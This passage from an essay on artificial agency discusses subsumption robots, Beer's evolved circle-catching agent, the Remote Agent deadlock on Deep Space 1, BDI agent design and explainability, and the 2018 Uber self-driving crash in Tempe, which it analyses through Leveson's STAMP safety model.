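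Making tea for guests is different. The host has to know how many people are coming, whether there is enough water, and whether the cups still to be placed will fit on the tray. Pouring and stirring may be situation-determined, but what is in front of the host at any moment doesn't settle how many cups to put out. Kirsh lists several kinds of activity with this feature:

- dealing with other agents, whose behaviour one has to predict;
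- preparing for dangers or events beyond the range of the senses;
- following a recipe or advice, which somebody else has stated from a different point of view;
- solving problems, such as how many sheets of paper will wrap a parcel;
- creative activities, such as much of language and music.

He argues that these activities require concepts. An agent with a concept can recognise a property that several things share, consider whether other things have it, and combine the concept with others. Herbert's can finder responds to a can-like shape in front of the laser. An agent with the concept of a can could also suppose that there is a can behind a closed door, or that the one on the desk belongs to somebody.

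Suppose a colleague says, "Leave the cans on Anna's desk, because she is collecting them." A person can act on this at once. Herbert's programmer could put an infrared beacon on the desk and add a layer that inhibits the hand near it, but would need another beacon and another layer for the next piece of advice. Although some arrangement of reflexes can handle almost any single instruction, Kirsh's point about advice is strong because people can use instructions that nobody prepared them for.

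Brooks answered complaints about what his robots couldn't do by writing that it would be unfair to say an elephant has no intelligence worth studying because it does not play chess. He argued that his approach should be allowed to develop in stages, as traditional AI had been. This is a fair defence of Herbert but a weaker reply to Kirsh, who was questioning Brooks's larger claim that most human activity works without concepts.

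Kirsh's own argument also falls short of a proof. He often says that it is "hard to see" how a system without concepts could do something, and he grants that finite state machines can cope with a future that depends in a simple way on the present. Toto could travel to a place far beyond the range of its sonar, using a map made of the same kinds of parts as its reflexes. Kirsh does make a good case for representations that an agent can recombine for new purposes. Toto's map is a small step in that direction, and Toto used it without a central part to read it.

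### Why the planner returned

Gat, who built robots at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, reports that subsumption robots were far faster at moving around without collisions than sense-plan-act robots, but that no later subsumption robot matched Herbert's abilities. He quotes a 1991 critique by Hartley, who found that the layers were not independent enough. Higher layers interfered with the inner workings of lower ones, so a small change at the bottom could mean redesigning the whole controller. Having layers communicate through the world seldom helped, because very similar states of the world could mean different things in different contexts. It was also sometimes right for a lower layer to override a higher one.

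Gat's own group kept the layers but changed how they interacted. In two of its robots, Tooth and Rocky III, the higher layers gave the lower ones advice or input instead of replacing their results. Tooth found foam coffee cups, picked them up and carried them to a light bulb that served as a beacon. Both robots ran dozens of trials without failing, though Gat concedes that Herbert had attempted a much harder task. Neither robot had a planner, so a robot can be reliable without one.

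They had another limitation, however. Nobody could give them a different task without rewriting their control program. Around 1991, at least three groups solved this problem in similar ways, with designs that had three main components. Gat's explanation for the similarity is that each component uses stored information differently:

- The *controller* runs fast feedback loops, such as following a wall, and stores as little as possible.
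- The *sequencer* chooses which loop should run and keeps a memory of what has happened so far.
- The *deliberator* does slow calculations about the future, such as planning.

Stored information can go out of date, which is why plans failed in the older robots. But a robot that stores nothing depends entirely on its sensors at each moment. Sonar that hits a smooth wall at an angle can bounce away from the robot, as light does off a mirror, so the wall seems to vanish. A robot does better if it remembers that the wall was there a moment ago. The three-component design keeps memory and prediction out of the fast loops and uses them where a delay or an error does less harm.

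This was only a partial return to central control. The feedback loops keep the robot moving safely while the deliberator is still working. In Gat's system, ATLANTIS, the sequencer also controls when the deliberator runs, so the component that plans furthest ahead does not control the system. These designs clearly restored the ability to give a robot a new task, usually by changing a goal stored as data. In Herbert, most of what an observer would call the goal was spread across the wiring, and a person could change it only by modifying the robot.

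### An agent whose dynamics we know

Nobody could write down equations for Herbert and a whole office. In 2003 Randall Beer, who studies simulated animals and robots, analysed a much simpler case, which *Beyond persons* (de Pinedo-Garcia and Noble, 2007) describes in detail. His agent can move only left and right along a track in a simulated two-dimensional world. Circles and diamonds fall towards it one at a time, and it should be under each circle when it lands but avoid being under the diamonds.

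Seven sensors, spread over 30 degrees, point upwards and give a stronger signal the closer an object is. They feed five neurons, which feed two motor neurons, one pushing left and one pushing right. In a network of this type, the activity *y* of each neuron changes according to an equation of the form

τᵢ d*y*ᵢ/d*t* = −*y*ᵢ + Σⱼ *w*ⱼᵢ σ(*y*ⱼ + θⱼ) + *I*ᵢ

Here τᵢ sets how slowly neuron *i* responds, *w*ⱼᵢ is the strength of the connection from neuron *j*, θⱼ shifts the level at which neuron *j* becomes active, σ is an S-shaped function with outputs between 0 and 1, and *I*ᵢ is the input from the sensors. The difference between the two motor outputs moves the agent, which changes the distances its sensors measure and therefore the inputs. The equations therefore describe the agent and its surroundings as one connected system.

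Beer evolved the connection strengths rather than choosing them himself. He started with many networks, scored each on how well it caught circles and avoided diamonds, and produced new generations from the best ones. The best agent succeeded in more than 97% of trials.

Beer found no part of that agent that detects circles or diamonds. The agent tends to move back and forth beneath a falling shape before staying under it or leaving. These movements help produce the sensor readings that distinguish the two shapes. Beer suggested that results like this cast doubt on whether theories of cognition need representation and computation. De Pinedo-Garcia and Noble accept his analysis, but they read him as also rejecting every description of what the whole agent does or knows.

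### From persons to artificial agents

Their reply uses Dennett's 1969 distinction between *personal* explanations, which concern a whole person, and *subpersonal* explanations, which concern the person's parts. If John drives to a shop because he wants milk and thinks the shop has some, those reasons are usually enough to explain the trip. If he crashes because he has a mild stroke, we have to mention his brain and blood vessels. The philosopher John McDowell extended the distinction to frogs, suggesting that we need a "froggy" explanation of why a frog flicks out its tongue (to catch what it saw as a fly) and a "sub-froggy" explanation of how its nervous system makes this possible.

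De Pinedo-Garcia and Noble extend the distinction again, to artificial agents that have no reasons and no language. They take an agent-level explanation to be about how an agent interacts with its environment, and a subagent explanation to be about the physical or computational conditions that make the interaction possible. They claim that agent-level explanations do not reduce to subagent ones, and that subagent explanations need agent-level concepts to pick out which features of the environment matter. For example, Beer's equations are interesting because they explain how the agent catches circles.

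### Is "catching circles" only a label?

A critic could answer that "catching circles" is just a name for a set of trajectories. A shape counts as a circle if its outline satisfies *u*² + *v*² = *r*², where *u* and *v* are distances from its centre, and as a diamond if |*u*| + |*v*| = *r*. The agent catches a shape if the horizontal distance between them is less than some fixed width when the shape lands. "It catches circles and avoids diamonds" then describes which starting positions lead to which final positions, and a computer could derive it by running the equations.

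This is a good objection to the claim about reduction. Catching doesn't reduce to the network alone, since an identical network in an empty world would catch nothing, but the critic can include the world, as Beer did. De Pinedo-Garcia and Noble say that someone who had only the equations would find it extremely difficult, perhaps impossible, to see that all this complexity served to catch circles. That may be true, but a fact can be hard to discover and still follow from other facts. The 6502's instruction set, for example, follows from the wiring, even though it was hard to find by the methods of neuroscience.

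The agent's failures, in roughly 3% of trials, give a better argument. Its neurons obey the same equations when it misses a circle as when it catches one. A miss is a mistake because Beer's procedure selected networks for catching circles, not because of anything in the equations. If a random number generator happened to produce the same network, that network would follow the same trajectories but would have no history that made some of them failures.

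The critic can reply as with the delivery robot at the wrong door, by widening the description, here to include the scoring rule and the history of selection. This is easier in a simulation than it would be for a frog, because the scoring rule is a piece of code, and it makes the claim about reduction much weaker. De Pinedo-Garcia and Noble also say that evolution by selection is enough to make something an agent, but they leave open whether it is necessary, so their argument doesn't settle whether a thermostat is an agent, or whether Herbert is, whose designers wired it by hand.

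The claim that the mechanistic analysis depends on agent-level concepts is easier to defend. Beer's equations imply countless facts, such as how far the agent travels in an average trial or how long one neuron stays above half its maximum. An analyst has to choose which of them to study. Beer compared trials with circles to trials with diamonds because the agent's task was to tell the two shapes apart.

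Letting a program sort the trajectories into groups would not free the critic from this choice. Somebody would still have to tell the program to compare the agent's position with the object's, rather than, for example, one neuron's activity at noon with its activity at midnight. That instruction already treats the agent's relation to the object as what matters. The program might well find one group that ends under the object and another that ends away from it, and find that the object's shape predicts the group, without anyone needing the idea of catching circles in advance. But this result would be the agent-level description that the critic wanted to do without.

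An analyst can also use the equations to correct an agent-level description. Selection involved only circles and diamonds, so "it catches circles" may be too narrow, since the agent might also catch ovals. Simulating the fall of an oval would test this. The analyst uses the agent-level description to choose which trials to compare, and the results may show that the description needs changing.

Philosophers who write about people disagree over whether the two kinds of explanation can influence each other in this way. *Personal and Subpersonal Explanation*, a conference abstract from 2026, contrasts two positions. Autonomists hold that personal explanations are independent of subpersonal ones, because personal explanations make sense of behaviour through beliefs, desires and rational standards. Zoe Drayson, in work published between 2012 and 2024, holds that personal explanations are those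 that apply psychological terms to the whole individual, and subpersonal explanations are those that apply them to its parts.

Neither position fits Beer's agent well. The agent has no reasons for an autonomist to cite, and nobody has found a part of it that "detects circles" or "prefers diamonds to be elsewhere". The abstract defends a third position, that the relation can differ from one term to another, and finds all the variants in Dennett's 1969 book. Dennett thought that someone who describes nerve signals is no longer talking about pain at all. He also thought that a person's real reason for an action corresponds to one of the action's causes, an event with the same content. He replaced the ordinary word "aware" with two technical terms, one for what a person can report and one for what merely guides behaviour, both with subpersonal criteria.

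This third position suits machines better because it lets us ask about each word separately. "Catch" can have a geometrical definition that covers the agent and the falling object. "Mistake" also requires a history of selection or a designer's purpose. "Decide" may need the treatment Dennett gave "aware". De Pinedo-Garcia and Noble note that Beer already treats the agent's decisions as features of the agent and its environment together, whereas people usually think of a decision as an event inside the agent. If Beer is right, the search for the moment when the network decides to avoid a diamond has to include the diamond's fall and the agent's movements beneath it.

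## NASA's Remote Agent: goals stored as data

Unlike Brooks's robots, Remote Agent had a planner and a stored list of things to achieve. NASA tested the program on the spacecraft Deep Space 1 in May 1999. Operators sent it goals, which it stored as data, and its components read them to work out what to do. An engineer could therefore open a file to see what the program was supposed to achieve. But less than a day into the test, the program failed to switch off the spacecraft's engine when it should have, and engineers could not learn why from the file.

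### Three components and their models

Ground controllers traditionally operate a spacecraft by sending it a detailed list of commands with a time for each. Bernard, Gamble and colleagues, in *Remote Agent Experiment*, describe a program that could work from goals instead. It had three main components:

- The planner and scheduler took a set of goals and the spacecraft's current state, and produced a timetable of tasks that would achieve the goals. Each plan took 50 to 90 minutes to compute.
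- The executive broke each task into commands, sent them to the spacecraft's ordinary flight software, and checked that they had worked.
- Livingstone, the diagnosis component, compared the commands with sensor readings, estimated the state of each device, and suggested repairs.

Each component used a model of the spacecraft, and the programmers kept this model separate from the code that reasoned with it. For example, the planner's model specified that the ion engine needed 2,416 watts to produce thrust and that the camera must not take pictures while the engine was thrusting.

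Livingstone looked for the most likely combination of working and broken devices that fitted the readings. Suppose the executive has commanded a switch to turn on. The switch's position sensor reads "off", but a current sensor detects a current. A stuck switch would explain the first reading, but then the current sensor would have to be faulty too. A faulty position sensor alone would explain both readings. If each fault occurs independently with a chance of one in a thousand, the single fault is about a thousand times more likely than the two faults together.

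### From a goal to a picture

The file of goals for the experiment, called the mission profile, contained only two. One was to spend an hour a day determining the spacecraft's orbit, and the other was to run the ion engine for at most 12 hours. The first goal led to pictures of asteroids in several steps:

1. A small component called the mission manager selected the goal for the coming period and passed it to the planner.
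2. The planner's model stated that determining the orbit required pictures of certain asteroids. The planner got the list of asteroids from the navigation software.
3. The planner scheduled a task, "take navigation images". The camera had to point at the asteroid during this task, so the planner also scheduled a turn if the spacecraft was facing another way.
4. When the time came, the executive broke the task into commands for individual pictures and checked that the camera stayed on.

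If the camera lost power, the executive would request a repair from Livingstone, such as resending the switch command. If every repair failed, the executive would discard the plan, put the spacecraft in a safe standby state, and request a new plan. The planner would then search for another way to achieve the same goals with the equipment that still worked.

The engineers also used the word "goal" in a simpler sense, for a state that the executive had to maintain for a specified time, such as a device being on. If the device turned off, the executive turned it back on. This is regulation, much like a thermostat's. The goal of determining the orbit was different, because the planner had to work out which states would achieve it.

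### What the experiment was for

The experiment set objectives for each component. The planner had to make plans on board, reject low-priority goals that could not be achieved, and replan after a failure. The executive had to carry out plans and respond when they failed, and Livingstone had to detect and repair faults. The team could not rely on real faults occurring at the right time, so it simulated them by feeding false readings to the program.

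Nayak, Bernard and colleagues report in *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment* that Remote Agent took control on the morning of Monday, 17 May. The team soon became worried because the planner was backtracking much more than it had in a rehearsal the day before. The engineers later discovered that the file of asteroids on the spacecraft differed from the one on the ground, so the planner had been solving a slightly different problem, though it still produced a correct plan.

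The program then made a new plan in response to a simulated fault in the camera switch, photographed asteroids, and started the engine. At about seven on Tuesday morning, the team realised that the program had not sent the command to stop the engine. The spacecraft was in no danger, and most of the program was still running, but the executive had stopped carrying out the plan. The engineers used low-level commands to collect more information and then ended the run. They estimated they had met 70% of the objectives.

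The team found the cause that afternoon and wrote a correction. The mission's managers refused to install it because nobody had tested it enough, but they approved a new six-hour run for Friday. During this run, a message about the engine's state never reached Remote Agent, so the program's record of the engine was wrong, though this did no harm. The team completed the remaining objectives and claimed 100% completion.

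That figure means the team had demonstrated every capability on the list, but it doesn't measure how reliably the program ran. If the list had included running for two days without getting stuck, Remote Agent would have failed that objective.

### Two processes waiting for each other

The fault was in how two processes in the executive took turns. Such processes share a processor, and a scheduler switches between them at times the programmers do not choose. *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*, by Havelund, Lowry and colleagues, prints the faulty code.

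Each process sometimes had to wait for a signal from the other. A counter recorded how many times each signal had occurred. Before waiting, a process compared the counter with the value it had saved earlier. If the counter had gone up, the signal had already come, and the process continued. Otherwise it went to sleep until the next signal.

Suppose process A has saved the value 5 for signal 1, which process B sends.

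| Step | Process A | Process B | Counter for signal 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Finds that the counter is still 5, so it is about to wait | Paused | 5 |
| 2 | Paused | Sends signal 1, but no process is asleep to receive it | 6 |
| 3 | Paused | Waits for signal 2 from A | 6 |
| 4 | Waits for signal 1 from B | Still waiting | 6 |

A will send signal 2 only after it wakes up, and B will send signal 1 again only after it receives signal 2. Neither can continue, a situation programmers call a *deadlock*. If B had sent its signal before step 1, A would have found the counter at 6 and continued. If B had sent it after step 4, the signal would have woken A. The deadlock happens only when the signal comes between A's check and A's wait. Programmers can prevent it by putting the check and the wait in a *critical section*, a piece of code that the scheduler is not allowed to interrupt.

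According to JPL's *Remote Agent Experiment Meets All Objectives* (1999), the team had run the program about 3,000 times on the ground without seeing this deadlock. Those runs were limited evidence of safety, because a fault that occurs on average once in 3,000 runs has a 37% chance of not appearing in that many. The timing on the spacecraft may also have made the deadlock more likely than on the ground.

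### Checking every order of events

A *model checker* is a program that searches through every order in which processes can take turns, so unlike testing, it doesn't depend on luck. Havelund and his colleagues at NASA's Ames Research Center had used one, called SPIN, on part of the executive in 1997. They spent about 12 person-weeks turning 3,000 lines of code into a 500-line model that SPIN could search. The searches took at most 20 seconds each.

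Havelund and colleagues found five errors. The paper's abstract calls all five concurrency errors, but the main text describes four of that kind and one harmless inefficiency. One of the four had the same pattern as the later deadlock. A process that watched for inconsistencies in the executive's records could check for changes, find none, and then miss a change that came just before it went to sleep. The team recommended a critical section to prevent this. After their analysis ended, programmers wrote the code that later failed in flight, in a part of the program that the analysis had not covered.

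After the failure, the flight team challenged the same group to find the bug without being told where it was. Some members read the code on Friday and picked out about 700 suspicious lines. Others built a small model of those lines in Java, and by Sunday morning a model checker had found the deadlock. The flight team had known the cause since Tuesday, so the mission did not depend on this result. A hint that the failure involved communication between two processes helped the group, as did its memory of the 1997 error. The exercise is therefore good evidence that a model checker can confirm a suspicion quickly, but weaker evidence that it could have found the fault in the whole program unaided.

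### What the goals explained

| Question | Answer | Where the answer was |
|---|---|---|
| Why did the spacecraft turn and break off communication? | To point its camera at an asteroid | Goals and plan |
| Why did the program make a second plan? | The camera switch seemed to be stuck | Plan and Livingstone's estimates |
| Why did the planner backtrack more than in rehearsal? | It had a different list of asteroids | Goals |
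| Why did the engine keep running? | Two processes were waiting for each other | Code |
| Why had this not happened on the ground? | The scheduler had never switched processes at the wrong moment | Code and timing |

The goals and the plan also helped with the fourth question, because without them nobody would have known that the engine should have been off. Records of the program's internal messages then narrowed the search by showing that the executive was still running, that it had not abandoned the plan, and that the problem went beyond a single missing command, but only the code showed why the plan had stalled.

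No part of the spacecraft had broken. The processor carried out every instruction correctly, but the instructions allowed a deadlock. Dennett had warned that predictions from the intentional stance fail when a system is badly designed. Here, someone who reasoned from the program's goals and information would have wrongly predicted that it would stop the engine.

JPL gave a more flattering account, in which Remote Agent "itself provided all the clues" to the bug. The program did send the records that the engineers used, but Livingstone could not have diagnosed a deadlock between the executive's processes, because it had no model of those processes. Bernard and colleagues list only hardware, such as switches, valves and thrusters, among the things it modelled.

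During the experiment, another program described events on board in simple English and emailed the descriptions to 2,000 subscribers. Its developers had prepared it only for the expected events, including the simulated faults, so it did not accurately describe the real software problems. An account in terms of goals and actions can therefore mislead readers just when something goes wrong, if its writer assumes that the program is working as intended.

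### Beliefs, desires and intentions

Some programs have data structures for beliefs and intentions as well as goals. The idea comes from the philosopher Michael Bratman, who argued in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987) that an intention is more than a strong desire. Someone who intends to catch the nine o'clock train stops comparing it with the bus, works out how to get to the station, and turns down a meeting at nine. Settling the choice lets a person with limited time think about what to do next.

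In the 1990s, the computer scientists Anand Rao and Michael Georgeff turned this idea into a design for software, called *belief-desire-intention* or BDI. Suppose an engineer rebuilt the delivery robot this way. Its beliefs would be a list of entries such as "the north path is open". Its desires, which programmers usually call goals, would include "parcel at door 12". It would also have a library of plans, each with a goal it serves and the conditions under which it applies. The robot would then repeat a cycle:

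1. Update the beliefs from the sensors.
2. Find the plans that serve a current goal and whose conditions match the beliefs.
3. Choose one and store it as an intention.
4. Carry out the next step of an intention.

If the robot finds the north path blocked, it deletes the intention to go that way but keeps the goal. On the next cycle it adopts the plan for the south path and turns back. In this design, an engineer can point to the entry for each belief, goal and intention, though Newell had said that an agent's knowledge need not correspond to any particular data structure.

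Rao and Georgeff also distinguished agents by how firmly they keep their intentions. A *blindly committed* agent keeps an intention until it believes it has succeeded. A *single-minded* agent also gives up if it believes success is impossible. An *open-minded* agent also gives up if it no longer has the goal. If the person behind door 12 cancels the order and the dispatcher deletes the goal, an open-minded robot will stop, but a single-minded one will deliver the parcel anyway. The two robots could have the same beliefs and goals at that moment and differ only in their rule for deleting an intention.

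### Is a variable called "goal" a goal?

A programmer can give a variable any name. In "Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity" (1976), the computer scientist Drew McDermott complained that his colleagues named parts of their programs after the abilities they hoped to produce, then treated the names as evidence that they had succeeded. If a researcher calls a procedure UNDERSTAND, readers may assume that it understands. McDermott suggested calling it G0034 instead and seeing whether the researcher could still convince anyone that it understood.

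Renaming the entries in Remote Agent's mission profile, along with every reference to them, would not change what the program did. The case for calling them goals must therefore rest on how the program used them, and there is good evidence that it used them as goals. The planner read the entries and derived tasks from them. When the simulated switch fault made the first plan unworkable, the program replaced that plan with a new one for the remaining goals.

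The entries were goals in the sense that they guided the program's choice of actions and remained in place when the plan changed. It doesn't follow that the program cared about them or understood what an orbit is.

McDermott's complaint applies more strongly to some of the language engineers use around such entries. Bernard and colleagues write that traditional software runs with "no knowledge of what the intended result was", which implies that Remote Agent had this knowledge. The difference is that Remote Agent stored a description of the intended result and used it to choose commands. This difference is real, but the word "knowledge" can suggest a larger one.

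Livingstone's estimates meet most of Cummins's conditions for a belief, because they came from evidence, changed when new readings arrived, and affected what the executive did. They could also be false, as the record of the engine was on Friday.

### Explaining one run at several levels

Because a BDI program stores its beliefs, goals and intentions as data, it can record every change to them. Yan, Burattini and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-level Explainability Framework for Engineering and Understanding BDI Agents*, use such records to explain a single run at three levels. The implementation level gives developers an explanation in the terms of Jason, a programming language for BDI agents. The design level gives designers one in terms of beliefs, goals and intentions. The domain level gives users and experts in the program's field one in terms of what they require the program to do.

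Their system groups the recorded events into larger events at the next level up, and each level has its own rule for what counts as an explanation. The delivery robot's turn shows how this could work. At the implementation level, the record might show that the program received a reading, updated its list of beliefs, removed one intention, selected plan 7, created another intention, and triggered the action "turn". The rule at this level explains each event by the closest goal linked to the same intention, so the robot turned because of the goal "parcel at door 12". At the design level, the rule explains each event by its closest cause. The robot turned because it had formed an intention to go south, and it formed that intention because of its goal. At the domain level, a user might read that the robot took a detour so that the parcel would still arrive that day.

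Yan and colleagues have built a prototype for the first two levels and left the third for future work. The third level would need information from outside the program, such as descriptions of how people intend to use it. They also suggest extending the framework to agents built on language models, whose goals are often sentences in a prompt.

The method would have trouble with a failure like Remote Agent's because it explains an event by earlier events, and the problem on Deep Space 1 was that an event did not happen. A record of the run would have stopped before the command to shut down the engine. The domain level might help, because a statement of what users require could show that a shutdown was missing. To explain why, the engineers would still need a record of the processes that run the BDI program, one level below the framework's three.

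### Whose goals are they?

In *Human Goals are Constitutive of Agency in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, Popa argues that an AI system's goals belong to the people who design and approve it. Popa accepts that a system can be an agent in a minimal sense if it is distinct from its surroundings, acts by itself, and follows a goal or norm. An animal's goal may be survival, whereas a machine's goal comes from a problem that people want to solve. The machine may set its own goals, but only as steps towards solving that problem.

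Remote Agent's planner produced the sub-goal of pointing the camera at an asteroid, but people had decided that the program should determine the orbit. One of its sub-goals also shows that a program's records can mislead readers about why people want something. The mission's managers did not want Remote Agent to switch off the camera, because they worried about the effects of temperature changes. The team therefore kept the simulated switch fault active for the whole two-day run. According to the program's records, the camera stayed on because the switch was stuck, but the real reason was the managers' concern, which the program did not represent.

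For Popa, the main consequence is that people are responsible for the harm a machine does, even through behaviour that it learned for itself. Some philosophers argue that nobody is responsible in such cases. Popa discusses a Mars rover that learns new ways of exploring and falls into a hole. The fall defeats the purpose people built it for, so they should have designed it to cope with such accidents, or should improve the next one. On this view, the people who wrote, tested and approved Remote Agent shared responsibility for the engine, and the program had none.

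The argument seems right about responsibility for a program like this, but it moves rather quickly from who set a goal to whose goal it is. An employee may get a goal from her manager and still make it her own. Popa replies, in effect, that human adults, unlike current machines, can pursue goals of their own. That may well be true, but then the difference lies in what humans can do with a goal, not only in who set it.

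Dennett's example of a vending machine raises a different problem, which is that a machine's purpose can change after it is built. The machine accepts American quarters. When a coin passes its tests, the machine enters a state that Dennett calls Q, which means roughly "this is a quarter". If it accepts a worthless metal disc, it has made a mistake. Suppose somebody ships the machine to Panama, where some quarter-balboa coins have the same size, weight and metal as American quarters. If a drinks business owner there chose it because it detects these coins, Q now means "this is a quarter-balboa". Accepting an American quarter is now a mistake, although nothing inside the machine has changed.

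Dennett thinks that if the machine arrived in Panama by accident, its first acceptance of a balboa would mean nothing. Accepting balboas would take on its new meaning once somebody noticed the machine could do it and put the machine to use. The machine's purpose therefore depends on its users as well as its makers. Popa could accept this, since the purpose still comes from people, but anyone tracing responsibility would have to look beyond the design team.

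Dennett also concludes that human goals are derived from something else's purposes, though Popa's argument does not need this claim. Many philosophers accept his account of the vending machine but hold that human thoughts have a meaning that does not derive from anyone else's purposes. Dennett asks them to imagine a robot designed to protect its builder, who will sleep until the year 2401. The robot would have to make its own plans and might even abandon the sleeper for another project. Those philosophers would say that its goals are still only derived. But natural selection shaped humans in much the same way, as vehicles for preserving genes, so Dennett argues that the same must be true of human goals.

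A critic can object that natural selection has no purposes from which ours could derive. Dennett acknowledges the difficulty but answers that selection can favour a design for one reason and not another without representing any reasons. People who find this unconvincing can still accept his claim about machines. Before the flight, Remote Agent ran the same scenario on ground computers, where the goal of running the engine for at most 12 hours was about a simulated engine. On Deep Space 1, the same entry was about a real engine because engineers had connected the program to one.

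## The 2018 Tempe crash: control across a car, its software and its operator

Remote Agent's engine kept running because of a timing fault in one component. A self-driving car under test is harder to explain because it shares control with a person, and other people decide how the two share it. On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Software was driving, and an employee sat behind the wheel to supervise it.

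The main account of the crash is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents. Its investigators found no mechanical defect in the car, and the software had reported no sensor or system failure during the trip.

### From detection to braking

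Uber had fitted a Volvo XC90 with its own sensors and driving software, which worked in stages:

- *Detection* located objects around the car with eleven cameras, eight radars and a lidar, which measures distance with laser light.
- *Classification* labelled each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other".
- *Path prediction* estimated where an object would go, based on its earlier positions and a typical goal for its class. A vehicle in a traffic lane, for example, had the goal of following the lane. An object labelled "other" had no goal, and the software assumed it would stay where it was.
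- *Planning* chose a path and speed for the car that would avoid the predicted paths.
- *Emergency braking* had its own rules, which applied when avoiding a collision would take more than moderately hard braking.

The path predictor applied a crude version of Dennett's intentional stance, since it attributed goals to objects in traffic and used them to predict movement. It had no goal to attribute to a pedestrian away from a crosswalk. It could still predict that she would cross if the software kept labelling her a pedestrian and tracked her movement. But whenever the label changed, the predictor did not use the object's earlier positions.

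The woman was crossing from left to right, and the car was in the right-hand lane.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | 45 | Other | Not moving |
| 4.2 | 45 | Vehicle | Not moving |
| 3.9 | 45 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 45 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between the previous two |
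| 2.6 | 45 | Bicycle | Not moving |
| 2.5 | 45 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 1.5 | 44 | Other | Not moving, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | 43 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around the object. At 1.2 seconds that was no longer possible, and the emergency rules took over. They first suppressed braking for one second so that the software could check that the hazard was real or the operator could take control. The software did not alert the operator when this delay began. After the delay, it would brake as hard as its limits allowed only if that could still prevent the collision. Braking could no longer do so, so 0.2 seconds before impact the software sounded an alert and started to slow the car gently.

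Without the one-second delay, but with the same limits on braking, the car would still have hit the woman at roughly 30 to 35 mph, compared with the actual 39. The software could increase its braking by only 5 m/s² each second, up to a maximum of 7 m/s², so it needed 1.4 seconds to reach full strength. Braking that builds up at this rate for *t* seconds reduces the speed by ½ × 5 × *t*² metres per second. In the 1.2 seconds before impact, that is 3.6 m/s, or about 8 mph. The car was also slowing a little for a planned turn. It lost much more time in the 4.4 seconds between first detecting her and recognising an emergency.

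The operator was looking down for most of that time. According to phone records, a television show was streaming to her phone throughout the trip. She looked down about six seconds before the impact and looked up about one second before it. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before the impact and braked 0.7 seconds after it.

### Looking for the broken part

Most of the modules did what their designers had specified. The radar detected the woman from about 350 feet away. The path predictor discarded her earlier positions, as its rules required, and the planner avoided the predicted paths it was given. As designed, the braking software waited for a second and then did not brake hard. The Volvo's own emergency braking was off because Uber's engineers had set it to switch off whenever their software was driving.

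The classifier comes closest to being a broken part, because it never labelled the woman as a pedestrian. But Uber was testing the software because it still made mistakes, and a safe design would have allowed for this one. The operator also failed to do her job. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the woman and start responding in time to prevent the crash.

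Several other changes might have saved her life. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements with its own emergency braking switched on. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Uber simulated the crash with software from September 2018, which kept an object's history when its label changed and allowed for pedestrians crossing away from crosswalks. The simulated car began to brake more than four seconds before the original impact and did not hit her. Both companies had a stake in the results, and Volvo assumed that its sensors worked perfectly. But in an independent British test on a closed track, with a motorised dummy pushing a bicycle, a standard XC90 also either stopped in time or slowed down a great deal.

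If any of several changes would have prevented the crash, calling one factor *the* cause requires a further reason. The safety engineer Nancy Leveson (2004), in *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems*, argues that investigators often supply that reason without noticing, by tracing events backwards and stopping when they reach someone or something suitable to blame.

Leveson's example is an airliner that crashed near Cali, Colombia, in 1995. The pilot wanted to fly towards a radio beacon called Rozo, but when he typed "R" into the flight computer, it selected a different beacon and the aircraft turned towards mountains. The crash could be explained by the pilot's failure to check the new course, the airline's failure to warn pilots about duplicate names, the chart's use of "R" for Rozo when the computer did not use it, or the lack of a common industry standard for such databases.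 Leveson lists seven explanations of this kind. Each links what the pilot wanted to what he typed, and an airline that acted on only one would leave the other problems in place.

The NTSB avoided the most serious form of this mistake. It named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, but it also listed contributing factors, including Uber's poor risk assessment and Arizona's weak oversight. The list doesn't explain how these factors were connected, which Leveson's model is meant to do.

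### Safety as a control problem

In her STAMP model (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), Leveson treats safety as a property of a whole system in its surroundings. An engineer can test a valve alone to measure how reliably it opens, but whether the valve is safe depends on the plant around it. Likewise, a rule that delays braking for a second may be reasonable in a car with an alert driver but dangerous in a car without one.

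In STAMP, a system stays safe as long as its behaviour respects certain constraints, such as "the car must not drive into a person". A hierarchy of controllers enforces these constraints. Some controllers are programs, some are people, and some are organisations. Each needs four things:

1. a goal;
2. some way to act on the process it controls;
3. a model of that process;
4. feedback about the state of the process.

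A thermostat meets all four conditions in a simple form. For the third, Leveson cites Conant and Ashby's good regulator theorem, which proves much less than their paper's title suggests. Asking what a controller assumes about the process it controls is still useful, because a wrong assumption can make a correctly executed command dangerous.

Each level constrains the one below through laws, company rules or commands, and receives feedback about whether these constraints are working. An accident happens when a constraint is missing or unenforced, or when the feedback is missing or wrong. The table applies this to the Tempe crash.

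| Controller | Model of what it controls | Missing constraint | Missing feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Braking software | Predicted paths of nearby objects | Brake hard even if that only softens the impact | The woman's earlier positions |
| Operator | Her idea of the road and of what the software can handle | An effective barrier to using a phone | A warning that the software was waiting for her |
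| Uber | Its assumptions about its operators and software | A safety plan and a second person in the car | Regular checks of the camera recordings |
| State and federal regulators | Whatever companies chose to tell them | A review before testing on public roads | Compulsory safety reports |

The braking software's goal was to avoid collisions without braking hard for hazards that did not exist. The Volvo's factory system could have acted as a second controller, but its radars used the same frequencies as Uber's, and the brakes had no rule for choosing between commands from the two systems. Uber's engineers therefore switched the factory system off. After the crash, Uber changed its radar frequencies and worked with Volvo on rules for which system should have priority.

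The operator's goal was to watch the road and take over in an emergency. She had the authority to do so, since steering, braking or accelerating would immediately disengage the software, but she did not know what was currently happening on the road. For one second the software waited for her to act, while she was presumably relying on it. She had completed the same route 73 times with the software driving, which must have made it seem dependable. People watch an automated system less carefully as it fails less often, so improving the software can make its supervision worse. The NTSB calls this decline in attention *automation complacency*.

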